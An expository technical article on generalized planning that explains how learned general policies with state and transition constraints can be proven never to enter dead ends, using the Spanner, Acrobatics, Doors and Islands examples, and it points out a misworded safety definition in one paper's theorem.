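# Proving that a learned policy never enters a forbidden transition in any problem of a class

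## Policies meant for a whole class of planning problems

Automated planning is the study of how a program, called a planner, can work out which actions lead from a starting situation to a goal. A planner usually solves one problem at a time. After finding a way to restack five blocks, it starts over when given six. Generalized planning looks for a *general policy*, a single rule for acting that works on every problem in a family, such as restacking any number of blocks. These families are usually infinite, but the program learns the policy from only a few small problems.

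In some classes of planning problems, the agent can undo a wrong step and loses only time. In others, one wrong step makes the goal permanently unreachable, and a policy that behaves well on its training problems may still take such a step on a larger, untested problem. A proof that the policy never does so on any problem in the class must cover infinitely many executions, and the claim needs fairly exact definitions before it makes sense.

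### Domains, instances and the man with the spanners

A planning problem consists of a *domain* and an *instance*. The domain is shared by all problems of one kind and contains *predicates*, which stand for properties and relations, and *action schemas*, which are templates for actions. The instance adds a list of objects, an initial state and a goal. Predicates and action schemas both have blanks for objects. Filling in a predicate's blanks gives an *atom*, such as "spanner s1 is at location l1", and filling in a schema's blanks gives a *ground action*. A *state* is the set of atoms true at some moment. A ground action can be applied in any state that contains its preconditions, and applying it adds some atoms, deletes others and leaves the rest unchanged. The goal is also a set of atoms, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state. These definitions are standard and follow *Learning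 Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (Hofmann and Geffner, 2024).

Spanner is a small domain from the International Planning Competition. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a benchmark for reasoning about actions, reprints its code in PDDL, the usual language for planning domains. The domain has six predicates and three action schemas. A man can walk from one location to another if a link runs from the first to the second. He can pick up a spanner at his location. He can also tighten a loose nut at his location if he carries a usable spanner, which then becomes unusable. No schema lets him put a spanner down or repair a used one.

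In the class of problems considered here, the man starts empty-handed in a shed. A one-way path leads from the shed through some number of locations to a gate, where all the nuts are. There are at least as many usable spanners along the path as loose nuts, and the goal is to tighten every nut. The path may have any length, so the class is infinite. The one-way path and the guarantee of enough spanners come from the choice of instances, not from the domain.

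In one small problem of the class, the path runs from the shed through l1 and then l2 to the gate. There is one spanner at l1 and two at l2. Two nuts are at the gate, so there is one spanner to spare.

A state is *reachable* if some sequence of actions leads to it from the initial state. A reachable state is *alive* if the agent can still get from there to the goal, and a *dead end* if it cannot. (Hofmann and Geffner count goal states as alive; some other authors exclude them by convention.) Suppose the man has picked up the spanner at l1 and now stands at l2, where the other two spanners are. That state is alive. If he walks on to the gate without picking up either, he reaches a dead end, because he has one usable spanner for two loose nuts and no link leads back. The step that took him there is a *critical transition*, a step from an alive state to a dead end.

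The man could safely have skipped the spanner at l1 if he had taken both at l2. In general, he is in a dead end exactly when there are more loose nuts than usable spanners in his hands, at his location and further along the path combined.

### What a policy is

A plan is a fixed list of actions, while a policy is more like a standing instruction. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) defines a policy for a single problem as a set of transitions, where a transition is a pair of states such that some ground action leads from the first to the second. The conference tutorial *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (Geffner and Bonet, 2026) describes such a policy as a classifier that sorts transitions into good and bad. The agent follows the policy by taking any good transition, so it may have several options or none.

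A *policy trajectory* is a sequence of states that starts in the initial state and in which the policy allows every step. It is maximal if it cannot be extended. The policy *solves* the problem if every maximal trajectory is finite and ends in a goal state. A policy therefore does not solve the problem if reaching the goal depends on which permitted steps the agent chooses.

A general policy has to supply such a set of transitions for each instance of the class, and it cannot do so by naming actions. Bonet and Geffner (2018) explain why in *Features, Projections, and Representation Change for Generalized Planning*. In a corridor one cell wide, "if left of the target, move right" makes sense at any length, because every corridor has the same two actions. In Blocksworld, the standard domain in which a gripper stacks and unstacks blocks, "pick up the clear block above x" means taking block a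 off block b in one instance and block c off block d in another. The instances share action schemas but no ground actions. Similarly, in Spanner, an instruction to pick up s3 cannot be followed on a path with two spanners. The instances of a domain do share a vocabulary for describing states and how they change.

### Rules over features

The elements of that vocabulary are *features*, functions that give each state either a truth value or a non-negative whole number and that make sense on every instance of the domain. Three numbers will do for Spanner:

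- c, the number of usable spanners on the ground where the man stands
- d, the number of links between the man and the gate
- n, the number of loose nuts

All three features are defined from the domain's predicates. The feature n is the number of loose objects, c is the number of usable objects at the man's location, and d is found by following the links from the man to the place where the nuts are. Learning programs build large pools of candidate features in much this way, by combining predicates according to a grammar, and then select a few.

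A rule has the form C ↦ E. The condition C can require a truth-valued feature to be true or false, and a number to be zero or above zero. The effect E describes how features change. A transition from state s to state t satisfies the rule if it passes the following test:

1. Every condition in C holds in s.
2. If E sets a truth-valued feature to true or false, the feature has that value in t.
3. If E marks a number with ↓, the number is strictly smaller in t than in s; if E marks it with ↑, it is strictly larger.
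4. If E marks a feature with a question mark, the feature may change in any way or not at all.
5. If E does not mention a feature, the feature has the same value in t as in s.

The policy consists of all transitions that satisfy at least one rule. For Spanner three rules are enough:

- {c > 0} ↦ {c↓}
- {c = 0, d > 0} ↦ {d↓, c?}
- {c = 0, d = 0, n > 0} ↦ {n↓}

Under these rules, the man picks up a spanner if there is one where he is, otherwise walks towards the gate, and tightens nuts once he gets there. The rules don't name these actions, though. A step counts as "picking up" because it lowers c and leaves d and n unchanged, which no other action does. The second rule has a question mark because the man may find new spanners when he walks on.

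On the small instance the policy produces this run:

| Step | c | d | n | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start, in the shed) | 0 | 3 | 2 | |
| walk to l1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | second |
| pick up a spanner | 0 | 2 | 2 | first |
| walk to l2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | second |
| pick up a spanner | 1 | 1 | 2 | first |
| pick up a spanner | 0 | 1 | 2 | first |
| walk to the gate | 0 | 0 | 2 | second |
| tighten a nut | 0 | 0 | 1 | third |
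| tighten a nut | 0 | 0 | 0 | third |

He may take the two spanners at l2 in either order, and at the gate any usable spanner fits either nut. This gives 24 trajectories, each eight steps long and ending with both nuts tight. The policy is slightly stricter than necessary, since it makes him carry a third spanner he never uses.

The safety of these rules depends on the fifth clause of the test, which is easy to overlook. If the man is again at l2, with two spanners on the ground, and walks straight to the gate, c is 2 before the step, so the condition of the first rule holds. After the step c is 0, because there are no spanners at the gate, so c has fallen as the rule requires. The step is disqualified only because d has gone from 1 to 0 and the first rule's effect does not mention d. If unmentioned features could change freely, the rule for picking up spanners would also permit walking away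 from them.

A rule's condition can distinguish zero from more than zero but not five from six, so conditions on three features can distinguish at most eight situations, however long the path is. An effect records that a number fell but not by how much. Because the rules omit these details, a few of them can apply to infinitely many instances. Learned policies can be this compact. In Bonet and Geffner's 2025 experiments, a program learned a Spanner policy that also had three features and three rules, though not necessarily the same ones. Its last round of learning used ten good transitions and one bad one, all from a single instance.

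### Actions with more than one outcome

In Spanner, every action has one result. In a *fully observable non-deterministic* (FOND) problem, an action may have several possible outcomes, and the agent sees which one occurs but does not control it. In Acrobatics, one of Hofmann and Geffner's benchmarks, an acrobat must reach the far end of a beam, and the only ladder is at the near end. When she walks along the beam, she may fall to the ground, and when she jumps over a segment, she may fall and break her leg, after which she cannot move.

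No policy can guarantee that such an acrobat arrives within a fixed number of steps, since she might fall off at every attempt. Planners therefore assume *fairness*, which means that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action occurs infinitely often. Under this assumption, an acrobat who keeps climbing back up and retrying the same step will sometimes stay on the beam. A policy is a *strong cyclic solution* if every maximal trajectory that is fair reaches the goal. One example is "walk, never jump, and go back to the ladder after a fall". Hofmann and Geffner point out that if the outcomes have positive probabilities, the strong cyclic solutions are exactly the policies that reach the goal with probability 1.

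The *determinization* of a FOND problem is the classical, deterministic problem in which the agent chooses the outcome of each action. In the determinized Acrobatics, "jump and land" and "jump and break a leg" are two separate actions, and the acrobat picks the first. This makes the problem easier to search but hides some of its dangers. Every dead end of the determinization is also a dead end of the FOND problem, but the FOND problem can have dead ends that the determinization lacks.

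In Doors, another of their benchmarks, a player moves through a row of rooms and cannot go back. Doors open and close at random as he enters a room, and the key to the last door is in the first room. If he has left the first room without the key and is still several rooms from the end, he is in a dead end of the FOND problem, because the last door may be shut when he reaches it and he cannot try again. In the determinization, he chooses the outcome in which the door is open, so the same state is alive.

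A class of problems is *closed* if restarting any of its problems from any alive state gives another problem in the class. All the solvable problems of a domain together form a closed class, since an alive state is by definition one from which a solution exists. The Spanner class is not, strictly speaking, closed. If the small instance is restarted with the man at l2 holding one spanner, he no longer starts from the shed, so the new problem is outside the class. Adding all the problems that start partway through in this way makes the class closed.

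Hofmann and Geffner assume closed classes so that uncertainty about an action's outcome can be treated as uncertainty about where a problem begins. For example, a policy that solves every restarted problem can treat an acrobat who has just fallen off the same as one who starts on the ground. This doesn't work for outcomes that are dead ends, because no solvable problem starts from them.

### Three ways to fail

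For classical problems, Bonet and Geffner characterise success completely in their 2025 paper. Their Theorem 1 establishes that a policy solves a problem if and only if it has three properties. It is *safe*: no policy trajectory reaches a dead end. It is never stuck: in every alive, non-goal state that it reaches, it allows some step. And it never runs forever: no policy trajectory is infinite. Theorem 2 carries the result over to classes, so a general policy solves a class exactly when all three properties hold on every instance. (Bonet and Geffner's word for "never stuck" is "closed", which has nothing to do with closed classes.)

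If the policy never runs forever, every maximal trajectory has a last state. That state cannot be a dead end, because the policy is safe, and it cannot be an alive state short of the goal, because the policy would have allowed another step. It must therefore be a goal state. Conversely, a policy that lacks any of these properties has a maximal trajectory that reaches a dead end, stops before the goal or never ends, so it fails to solve the problem.

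Each property can fail while the other two hold. Without the third Spanner rule, the man gets stuck at the gate with his spanners, even though the state is alive. If the second rule lacks the condition c = 0, he may walk past spanners he needs, which makes the policy unsafe.

No policy can run forever in this class, because each step uses up a link, a spanner on the ground or a loose nut, and none of them comes back. Bonet and Geffner's example of running forever is from Blocksworld. Two rules clear a target block by picking up a block from above it and putting that block down anywhere except above it. If the second rule also allows the block to go back above the target, the gripper can lift and replace the same block forever. For FOND problems this third property is too strict, since a strong cyclic solution may revisit states any number of times when actions have unlucky outcomes.

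Of the three, only running forever can sometimes be ruled out by reading the rules, without knowing anything about the instances. For example, if every rule lowers some number that no rule raises, no trajectory can be infinite. Bonet and Geffner build a more general test into their learning method. Safety cannot be checked by reading the rules alone. If the man with the loosened second rule is on a path whose links run both ways, he still walks past the spanners and arrives at the gate without enough of them, but he could go back, so the state is alive and the policy is merely stuck. The same rules that were unsafe on the original class are therefore safe on this one.

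## What "safe" and "sound" mean

Rules alone do not establish whether a policy is safe. One remedy is to specify the dangers separately, as Hofmann and Geffner do in their policies for FOND problems. Each policy has rules, which pick out steps worth taking, and *constraints*, which pick out things to avoid. The constraints are "sound" if they cover every danger in the class, and a policy is "safe" if it never runs into one. The two terms are easy to confuse, and a definition in Hofmann and Geffner's paper shows what can go wrong.

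### Constraints and the filter

A *state constraint* describes states to avoid. It is a condition on features, in the same form as the left-hand side of a rule. For Acrobatics, Hofmann and Geffner's program learned only one: the acrobat's leg is broken and she is not on the beam. A *transition constraint* describes steps to avoid. It has the full form C ↦ E of a rule, and a transition satisfies it by passing the same test as for a rule. Checking a state constraint therefore requires only the state after a step, while checking a transition constraint requires the states before and after it.

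Let R be a set of rules, B a set of state constraints and T a set of transition constraints. The rules and one set of constraints together define a *filtered policy*. In a state s it allows an action if both of these conditions hold:

1. At least one possible outcome of the action gives a transition from s that satisfies a rule in R.
2. No possible outcome matches a constraint. With B, this means that no outcome state satisfies a constraint. With T, it means that no transition from s to an outcome does.

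The two conditions are asymmetric because the agent chooses the action but not its outcome. When the acrobat is on the beam with her leg intact, the learned rule is to reduce her distance to the goal. If she walks, she may reach the next segment, which fits the rule, or fall to the ground unhurt. The fall fits no rule, but it matches no constraint either, so the filter allows walking. If she jumps, she may land further along the beam, which also fits the rule, or fall and break her leg. The second outcome matches the constraint, so the filter rejects jumping altogether. In a classical problem, where every action has one outcome, both conditions apply to the same transition.

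### What each word requires

A set B of state constraints is *sound* relative to a class Q if every reachable dead end in every problem of Q satisfies at least one constraint in B. A set T of transition constraints is sound relative to Q if every critical transition in every problem of Q satisfies at least one constraint in T.

Whether a set of constraints is sound depends on the class of problems. The empty set is unsound for Spanner because its one-way links create dead ends. If the links ran both ways, there would be no dead ends and the empty set would be sound. Adding problems to a class can only make soundness harder to achieve, since one uncovered critical transition in any problem makes the set unsound.

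The definition also sets no limit on how much the constraints forbid. For example, a constraint that matches every state is sound relative to any class.

A policy is *safe* for a class if none of its trajectories, on any problem in the class, contains a critical transition. This definition does not involve constraints. The three Spanner rules from the previous section form a safe policy without constraints, although the empty constraint set is unsound for Spanner. A policy that never allows a step is also safe.

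Bonet and Geffner define safety by dead ends rather than by critical transitions. The two versions agree whenever the initial state is alive.

**Fact 1.** A trajectory that starts in an alive state contains a critical transition if and only if it visits a dead end.

A trajectory that takes a critical transition visits a dead end, because the transition ends in one. Conversely, if a trajectory visits a dead end, some state comes just before the first one, because the initial state is alive. That earlier state is reachable and is not a dead end, so it is alive, and the step from it to the dead end is critical.

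Starting from an alive state matters because a classical policy for an unsolvable problem never makes a critical transition, since no state it reaches is alive. Hofmann and Geffner's classes contain only solvable problems, so this case does not arise. The argument also counts goal states as alive. Bonet and Geffner do not, so for them a step from a goal state into a dead end would not be critical, but the difference has no effect if the policy stops at the goal.

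**Fact 2.** If the constraints are sound relative to a class of solvable problems, the filtered policy is safe for that class, whatever the policy's rules are.

The proof for transition constraints is an induction on the number of steps. The initial state is alive. Suppose the trajectory has reached an alive state s and the policy allows an action there. If one outcome t of that action were a dead end, the transition from s to t would be critical, so by soundness it would satisfy a constraint in T, and the filter would have rejected the action. Every outcome is therefore alive, and by induction so is every state the policy can reach. The proof for state constraints is shorter because a dead-end outcome would itself satisfy a constraint in B.

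The filtered policy is safe whatever the rules are, even if they are random or allow every transition. It might also be useless, because the proof doesn't guarantee that any action passes the filter.

For state constraints, the proof needs less than full soundness. B has to cover only the border, which is the set of dead ends that the agent can enter directly from an alive state, because a policy that never enters the border never reaches the dead ends beyond it. Hofmann and Geffner's learning program therefore separates alive states from the border only.

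### Dead ends with a way back

In a classical problem, a dead end leads only to other dead ends. If a successor were alive, the agent could reach the goal through it, so the original state would not be a dead end.

In FOND problems, by contrast, a player can go from an alive state to a dead end and back to an alive state. In Doors, a player who set off without the key is in a dead end while he is several rooms from the end. If the last door happens to be open when he enters the second-last room, however, he is in an alive state, as Hofmann and Geffner point out, and he can walk through the door and reach the goal.

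Fact 1 still holds because its proof depends only on the first dead end on the trajectory. But while reaching the goal proves that a run was safe in a classical problem, it does not in a FOND problem, where the run may have contained a critical transition and still reached the goal by luck.

A related definition classifies actions rather than transitions. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) study problems with *fail states* to avoid and no goal to reach. They call a state safe if some policy starting from it never meets a fail state. A *fault* is a safe state paired with the policy's action there, when that action can lead to an unsafe state. If a broken leg counts as failure, the acrobat's jump is a fault, although only one of its two transitions is critical.

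Schmalz and Jain's safe states differ slightly from alive states. An agent locked in a harmless room, where it can walk in circles forever, is in a safe state by their definition but in a dead end by Hofmann and Geffner's. Schmalz and Jain describe a conversion that removes this mismatch. It adds an artificial goal as an extra possible outcome of every action in every non-fail state, and makes each fail state loop back to itself forever. Under fairness, an agent that avoids the fail states must eventually reach the artificial goal, so the unsafe states of the original problem are exactly the states of the new one that have no solution.

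They also use "safe" for both states and policies. A state is safe if *some* policy would keep the agent from ever making a forbidden transition from there, but an agent following a different policy may still make one.

### From the determinization to the FOND problem

Hofmann and Geffner use constraints to obtain FOND policies from classical ones. Let Q be a class of FOND problems and Q_D the class of their determinizations, in which the agent picks the outcomes. A policy for Q_D can succeed only because the agent picks favorable outcomes, so it needs a further property to carry over to Q.

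For their Theorem 1 that property is a version of safety suited to determinizations. Each time the classical policy picks an outcome, there must be a FOND action that has this outcome among its possible ones and has no dead end of the FOND problem among them. If Q is closed and all its problems are solvable, the theorem gives two constructions:

- From any policy that solves Q, one can construct a safe policy that solves Q_D. In each state it picks the outcome that begins the shortest run to a goal.
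- From any safe policy that solves Q_D, one can construct a policy that solves Q. For each outcome that the classical policy picks, it takes a FOND action that can produce this outcome and cannot produce a dead end.

The second construction requires a closed class so that the classical policy also has an instruction for alive states reached through unlucky outcomes.

Theorem 1 assumes that the dead ends are known, and Theorem 2 uses constraints instead. A classical policy is *B-safe* if every outcome it picks in a reachable state is a possible outcome of some FOND action that has no outcome satisfying a constraint in B. Theorem 2 states that if B is sound relative to Q, and the rules R encode a B-safe classical policy that solves Q_D, then the filtered policy built from R and B solves Q. Theorem 6 is the same result for transition constraints, with T sound and the classical policy *T-safe*.

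Theorems 2 and 6 both fail without closure. The proof of Theorem 2 uses it, but neither theorem's statement includes the word "closed". For example, suppose every acrobat in the class starts on the beam and jumping is impossible. The single rule "if you are on the beam, get nearer to the goal" solves the determinizations, where the acrobat can choose not to fall. In the FOND problems she may fall at the first step, and then no rule applies.

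Given closure, both theorems use the same reasoning. By Fact 2, the filtered policy reaches only alive states. If at least one action passes the filter in every alive state that is not a goal, the policy never gets stuck, so it can fail only by running forever.

To exclude that, consider the classical policy. It solves every restarted problem, so from each alive state its longest possible run to a goal has a finite length, the state's remaining length. Every action that passes the filter has at least one outcome that follows a rule, and this outcome reduces the remaining length. Take an infinite fair run of the filtered policy and, among the states it visits infinitely often, pick one with the smallest remaining length. The agent takes some action there infinitely often, so by fairness the outcome that follows a rule also occurs infinitely often. The run therefore visits a state with a smaller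 remaining length infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of state, so no such run exists.

This argument requires at least one action to pass the filter in each alive state. B-safety is much stricter, requiring every outcome the rules pick to belong to an action that passes. The learned Acrobatics rules are not B-safe, because "reduce the distance" selects the successful landing of a jump, and the only action that can produce that landing can also break the acrobat's leg. The filtered policy still works because she can always walk, and Hofmann and Geffner prove it correct by a separate argument. When each outcome belongs to only one action, B-safety means that the filter never rejects anything the rules propose. The constraints matter in cases like Acrobatics, where the rules are not B-safe.

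### A definition that leaves out T

Hofmann and Geffner define a general policy as T-safe if no trajectory of the policy on any instance of the class contains a critical transition. This definition differs from that of B-safety by more than the replacement of states with transitions. The wording is the same in the version they published at the IJCAI conference.

T does not appear in the condition. The condition is the definition of "safe" given above and is fine as a definition, but it is too weak as an assumption in Theorem 6. It does not connect the rules with the constraints that will filter them. Two small cases, constructed to test the assumption, show this gap.

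A sound set of constraints can forbid every transition. Take the Spanner class, closed as described earlier, with its three rules, and let T contain the single constraint {} ↦ {c?, d?, n?}. The empty condition holds in every state and the question marks accept any change, so every transition satisfies the constraint and T is sound. The rules solve every problem in the class, and none of their trajectories contains a critical transition, so they are T-safe as printed. The filtered policy therefore allows no transitions, and the man cannot leave the shed, even though all the assumptions of Theorem 6 hold.

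One might reply that nobody would choose such constraints. But the theorem can also fail when the constraints match the critical transitions exactly. Islands, another of Hofmann and Geffner's benchmarks, has a person who must get from one island to another. She can swim, at the risk of drowning, or walk to a bridge and cross it. (The original also has monkeys that may block the bridge, which this version leaves out.) Suppose there is one rule and one constraint:

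- Rule: {not drowned, not across} ↦ {across, at the bridge?}
- Transition constraint: {not drowned} ↦ {drowned, across?, at the bridge?}

The constraint covers exactly the transitions in which she drowns. In the determinization, "swim and arrive" is a separate action that satisfies the rule and takes her to the goal in one step without a critical transition. If she starts at the bridge, the same rule takes her across it. The rule therefore solves the determinizations and is T-safe under the definition as printed.

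In the FOND problem, the filter rejects swimming because she may drown. Walking to the bridge is harmless but fits no rule, since it does not take her across, so she is stuck on the shore in an alive state. Hofmann and Geffner's conference poster has an abstract example with the same cause, in which two policies solve the determinization but only one of them avoids the dead ends of the FOND problem.

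A more generous reading of "trajectory" could include every possible outcome of the FOND action. The swimmer's policy would then not be T-safe, because one of its trajectories would include drowning. But this reading doesn't help with the man in the shed, since every action in Spanner has only one outcome.

The stronger reading is modeled on B-safety. For every reachable state and every outcome the classical policy picks there, some FOND action must be able to produce that outcome and have no possible outcome whose transition satisfies a constraint in T. Neither case meets this condition.

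The proof of Theorem 6, in the appendix to the extended paper, relies on the stronger reading. It first uses the soundness of T and the filter, but not T-safety, to show that the filtered policy reaches no dead end. If the filtered policy were stuck in a non-goal state, every action there with an outcome that fits a rule would also have an outcome that fits a constraint. The proof concludes, "as π_D is T-safe", that the classical policy would offer no action there either, and so could not solve the class.

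That last inference is valid if T-safety forbids the classical policy from picking outcomes whose actions the filter would reject. It is invalid under the printed definition, and the shed and the shore are counterexamples, because in both cases the rules allow a step that the filter removes. The proof never uses the printed condition. Hofmann and Geffner also introduce the definition with the words "Analogously to state constraints", which suggests that they had the parallel in mind. The definition is probably just misworded, and with the stronger condition in its place the theorem holds for closed classes.

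Because of this slip, checking a learned policy against the printed definition would establish that the rules are safe on the determinization, but not whether the filtered policy, which is the one that runs, can move.

### Constraints for the man with the spanners

The constraints in this example are not learned; they only illustrate the definitions. To check whether they are sound, we can measure how close the man is to a dead end. Let u be the number of usable spanners in his hands, at his location or further along the path, and let the *margin* be u − n, where n is the number of loose nuts. By the earlier test, a reachable state is a dead end exactly when its margin is negative.

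The three kinds of action affect the margin in simple ways:

- Picking up a spanner moves it from the ground to his hands, so the margin stays the same.
- Tightening a nut uses up one spanner and one loose nut, so the margin stays the same.
- Walking on loses the spanners he leaves at his old location, so the margin falls by c, the number of usable spanners on the ground there.

A step is therefore critical exactly when he walks on from a location where the margin is at least zero but smaller than c.

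The transition constraint {c > 0} ↦ {d↓, c?} forbids him from walking on while a usable spanner is at his location. Every critical transition is a walk with c above zero that brings him closer to the gate, may change c, and does not change n, so it satisfies the constraint. The constraint is therefore sound on both the original class and the closed class.

By Fact 2, adding the constraint to any rules gives a safe policy. For instance, it repairs the loosened rules from the previous section, in which the second rule lacks the condition c = 0. The constraint stops the man from leaving spanners behind, and the rule for picking them up still gives him an action to take. The repaired policy solves the class, but Theorem 6 does not cover this case because the loosened rules do not solve the class on their own.

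How many harmless transitions the constraint forbids depends on the instances. In the Spanner problems of *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (2022), there are exactly as many spanners as nuts, so leaving one behind makes the problem unsolvable. From an alive state in these problems, the constraint forbids exactly the critical transitions. *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a problem with 14 spanners and 7 nuts. The man could leave any seven spanners behind, but the constraint requires him to carry all 14.

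A state constraint can express almost the same idea. Let b be the number of usable spanners on the ground behind the man, and let the constraint be {b > 0}. This constraint is sound because the problem starts with at least as many usable spanners as loose nuts, and each tightening removes one of each. If too few usable spanners are left in his hands, at his location and ahead of him, the missing ones must be behind him.

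On the original class, the three rules work with this constraint because the man picks up everything as he goes, so b stays at zero and the filter never blocks an action. The closed class also contains problems that start after he has left a spare spanner behind. These starting states are alive, since he still has enough spanners for the nuts, but b is already above zero and he can't lower it. Every action leads to another state with b above zero, so the filter blocks them all. The constraint is still sound and the filtered policy is still safe, but the policy doesn't solve every problem in the closed class.

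The transition constraint avoids this difficulty because it objects to the act of leaving a spanner and not to having left one. The small instance with one spanner at l1, two at l2 and two nuts brings out the difference. Suppose the man leaves the spanner at l1, then picks up one of the two at l2 and goes on to the gate:

| Step | State afterwards | {c > 0} ↦ {d↓, c?} | {b > 0} | Exact boundary |
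|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk from l1 to l2, leaving one spanner | alive, margin 0 | forbids | forbids | allows |
| pick up one spanner at l2 | alive, margin 0 | allows | forbids | allows |
| walk from l2 to the gate, leaving one spanner | dead end, margin −1 | forbids | forbids | forbids |

The last column needs a comparison of two counts, u < n, but conditions in rules and constraints can test only whether each count is zero. Suppose the man is at the gate with one usable spanner. The state is alive if one nut is loose and a dead end if two are, and both states can arise in the small instance. In both, u and n are above zero, and c, d and b can have the same values. Any state constraint built from zero tests on these features that forbids the dead end therefore also forbids the alive state.

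Looking at how the counts change does not help either. Suppose two nuts are loose and there are three usable spanners at l2, including any the man holds. If he walks on with one spanner and leaves two on the ground, he enters a dead end, but if he takes two and leaves one, he does not. In both cases u, c and d fall, b rises and n stays the same, and a rule records only the direction of each change, not its size.

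The comparison is easy to write in a feature language that can compare two counts. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a search heuristic for Spanner, written by a language model, that discards a state if the spanners in hand plus those still within reach are fewer than the loose nuts. *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning* (Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp, 2021) states the same condition and extends the usual feature language with features that compare two counts. Let p be such a feature, true when n is greater than u. Then the state constraint {p} covers exactly the dead ends, and the transition constraint {not p} ↦ {p, d↓, c?} covers exactly the critical transitions.

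"Soundness" has opposite meanings in these papers. Ståhlberg and colleagues call a dead-end detector "safe" if every state it reports is unsolvable, and they also use "soundness" for this property. Hofmann and Geffner use "soundness" to mean that no dead end goes unreported. Each choice suits its purpose, because a planner that wrongly discards a solvable state may miss the only plan, and a policy that overlooks a dead end may enter it.

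In Spanner, the constraint {b > 0} is sound in Hofmann and Geffner's sense, but as a dead-end detector it is not safe in Ståhlberg and colleagues' sense, because it also flags states where the man has left behind only a spare spanner. The constraint {u = 0, n > 0} is safe but not sound. It flags only states where nuts are still loose and no usable spanner is left within reach, which are certainly dead ends, but it misses the dead end where the man is at the gate with one spanner for two nuts.

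## The case for enforcing safety on small problems and testing on larger ones

The Spanner constraints in the last section came from someone who already knew where the dead ends are. A learning program lacks this information for a whole class, but it can find the dead ends in one small problem by listing all the reachable states and checking which can still lead to the goal. It can then require any policy it learns to be safe on that problem. Hofmann and Geffner's program does this for a handful of small problems, picks the simplest policy that meets the requirement, and tests it on larger problems.

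A policy that is safe on the small problems is expected to stay safe on larger ones if it is simple. Every small problem has quirks that a rule might rely on. On the small Spanner instance, for example, l2 is the only place that starts with two spanners, so a rule could single out l2 by a description that fits some other place, or no place, on a longer path. There are so many long descriptions that some will fit the training problems by luck. There are far fewer short ones, so one that sorts hundreds of transitions correctly probably reflects something that holds in general. Bonet and Geffner give some evidence for this, reporting that when earlier learners of this kind produced policies that were not the simplest, the policies did not generalize well. Neither paper treats the argument as a proof.

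### Labelling the dead ends

In a FOND problem, a path to the goal is not enough to make a state alive, because the agent may not get the outcomes that the path relies on. Hofmann and Geffner's program starts with an empty set D and repeats two steps until D stops growing:

1. In every state outside D, cross out each action that has a possible outcome in D.
2. Add to D every state that has no path to the goal using the actions that are left.

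Suppose a hiker stands at a fork. The left path drops to a ledge. He cannot climb back from it, so he can only jump, which either takes him to the goal or injures him. Once injured, he can do nothing. The right path leads to a trail, where walking on takes him to the goal or, if he loses his way, back to the fork. The five states are the fork, the ledge, the trail, injury and the goal.

| Round | Actions crossed out | States added to D | D afterwards |
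|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | injured | injured |
| 2 | jumping from the ledge | ledge | injured, ledge |
| 3 | going left at the fork | none | injured, ledge |

The first round does not count the ledge as a dead end, because a successful jump leads from it to the goal. The second round does, because the jump has been removed. The third round removes the left path, but the fork still has its route over the trail, so D does not change and the program stops. The only critical transition is the step from the fork to the ledge. The jump that injures the hiker is not critical, because he is already in a dead end when he makes it.

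Hofmann and Geffner's Theorem 4 states that D ends up containing exactly the dead ends. A policy that is sure to reach the goal cannot use a crossed-out action, because that action might lead to a state without a solution. If every path from a state to the goal uses a crossed-out action, that state has no solution either. From any other state, the agent can take the first step of a shortest path that avoids crossed-out actions. This never leads into D, and under fairness it eventually leads to the goal.

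### The logical theory

The program then passes the labelled states, their transitions and a pool of candidate features to clingo, a solver that looks for the cheapest way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. These conditions have three kinds of variable:

- Good(s, s′) is true if the policy's rules should pick out the transition from s to s′.
- Select(f) is true if the policy uses the feature f.
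- V(s, d) assigns to the state s a distance d from the goal.

Two conditions deal directly with safety. Let Safe(s) be the set of actions in s that have no dead end among their outcomes.

- For every alive state s, Good(s, s′) is true for at least one outcome s′ of at least one action in Safe(s).
- For every alive state s and dead end s′, Good(s, s′) is false.

The conditions on V prevent the policy from looping. Goal states have distance 0, every alive state has exactly one distance, and an action that can produce a good transition must have at least one outcome with a smaller distance than the state in which the action is taken.

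The remaining conditions make sure that the selected features are rich enough to express all this. Say that a feature *separates* two states if it is zero or false in one of them and positive or true in the other. Each of the following pairs must have at least one selected feature that does the job:

- a goal state and a non-goal state, which the feature must separate
- an alive state and a dead end, which the feature must separate
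- a good transition and any other transition, where the feature must separate the two starting states or change in a different direction

The acrobat shows why there are two safety conditions. The learned rule for reducing her distance also picks out the landing of a jump, because the policy's three features do not distinguish this transition from walking forward. The second safety condition does not rule this out, because she lands in an alive state. The first condition saves the policy by guaranteeing that some safe action, here walking, is also good.

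Clingo looks for the solution whose selected features have the smallest total complexity. The complexity of a feature is the number of grammar steps needed to build it. In the experiments, the program used features of complexity up to 15.

The program extracts the policy from the solution. Each good transition from s to s′ gives one rule. The rule's condition records whether each selected feature is zero or false in s, and its effect records which features rise and which fall. Many transitions give the same rule, so the program drops the duplicates. Each dead end likewise gives a state constraint that records which selected features are zero or false there.

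Every dead end in the training problems thus matches a constraint, so the constraints are sound for those problems and, by Fact 2, the filtered policy is safe on them. By Theorem 3, the conditions have a solution exactly when some policy over the pool solves the training problems and its features separate dead, alive and goal states.

### Why separation asks for more than soundness

Soundness requires every dead end to match a constraint. The separation condition also requires that no alive state in the training problems match one. The second requirement keeps the filter from rejecting any action whose outcomes are all alive, but it can force the program to learn distinctions that a safe policy does not need.

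The learned policy for Doors is an example. It has four truth-valued features:

- G: the player is in the final room
- S: the player is in the first room
- K: the player has the key
- F: the player is in the second-last room and the last door is open

The learned constraint is {¬G, ¬S, ¬K, ¬F}. Hofmann and Geffner point out that a solution from the initial state does not need F. The program includes F because the separation condition requires a feature that distinguishes the dead ends from the lucky state, in which a player without the key finds the last door open.

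The shorter constraint {¬G, ¬S, ¬K} would already be sound. It also matches the lucky state at the open door, but this does no harm. A player in the first room can take the key before leaving, and a player already at the open door can step into the final room, which the constraint does not match.

With state constraints, the program needed five training problems and four features with a total cost of 19, compared with three training problems and three features with a total cost of 11 with transition constraints. A transition constraint can forbid the player from leaving the first room without the key, regardless of the last door's state.

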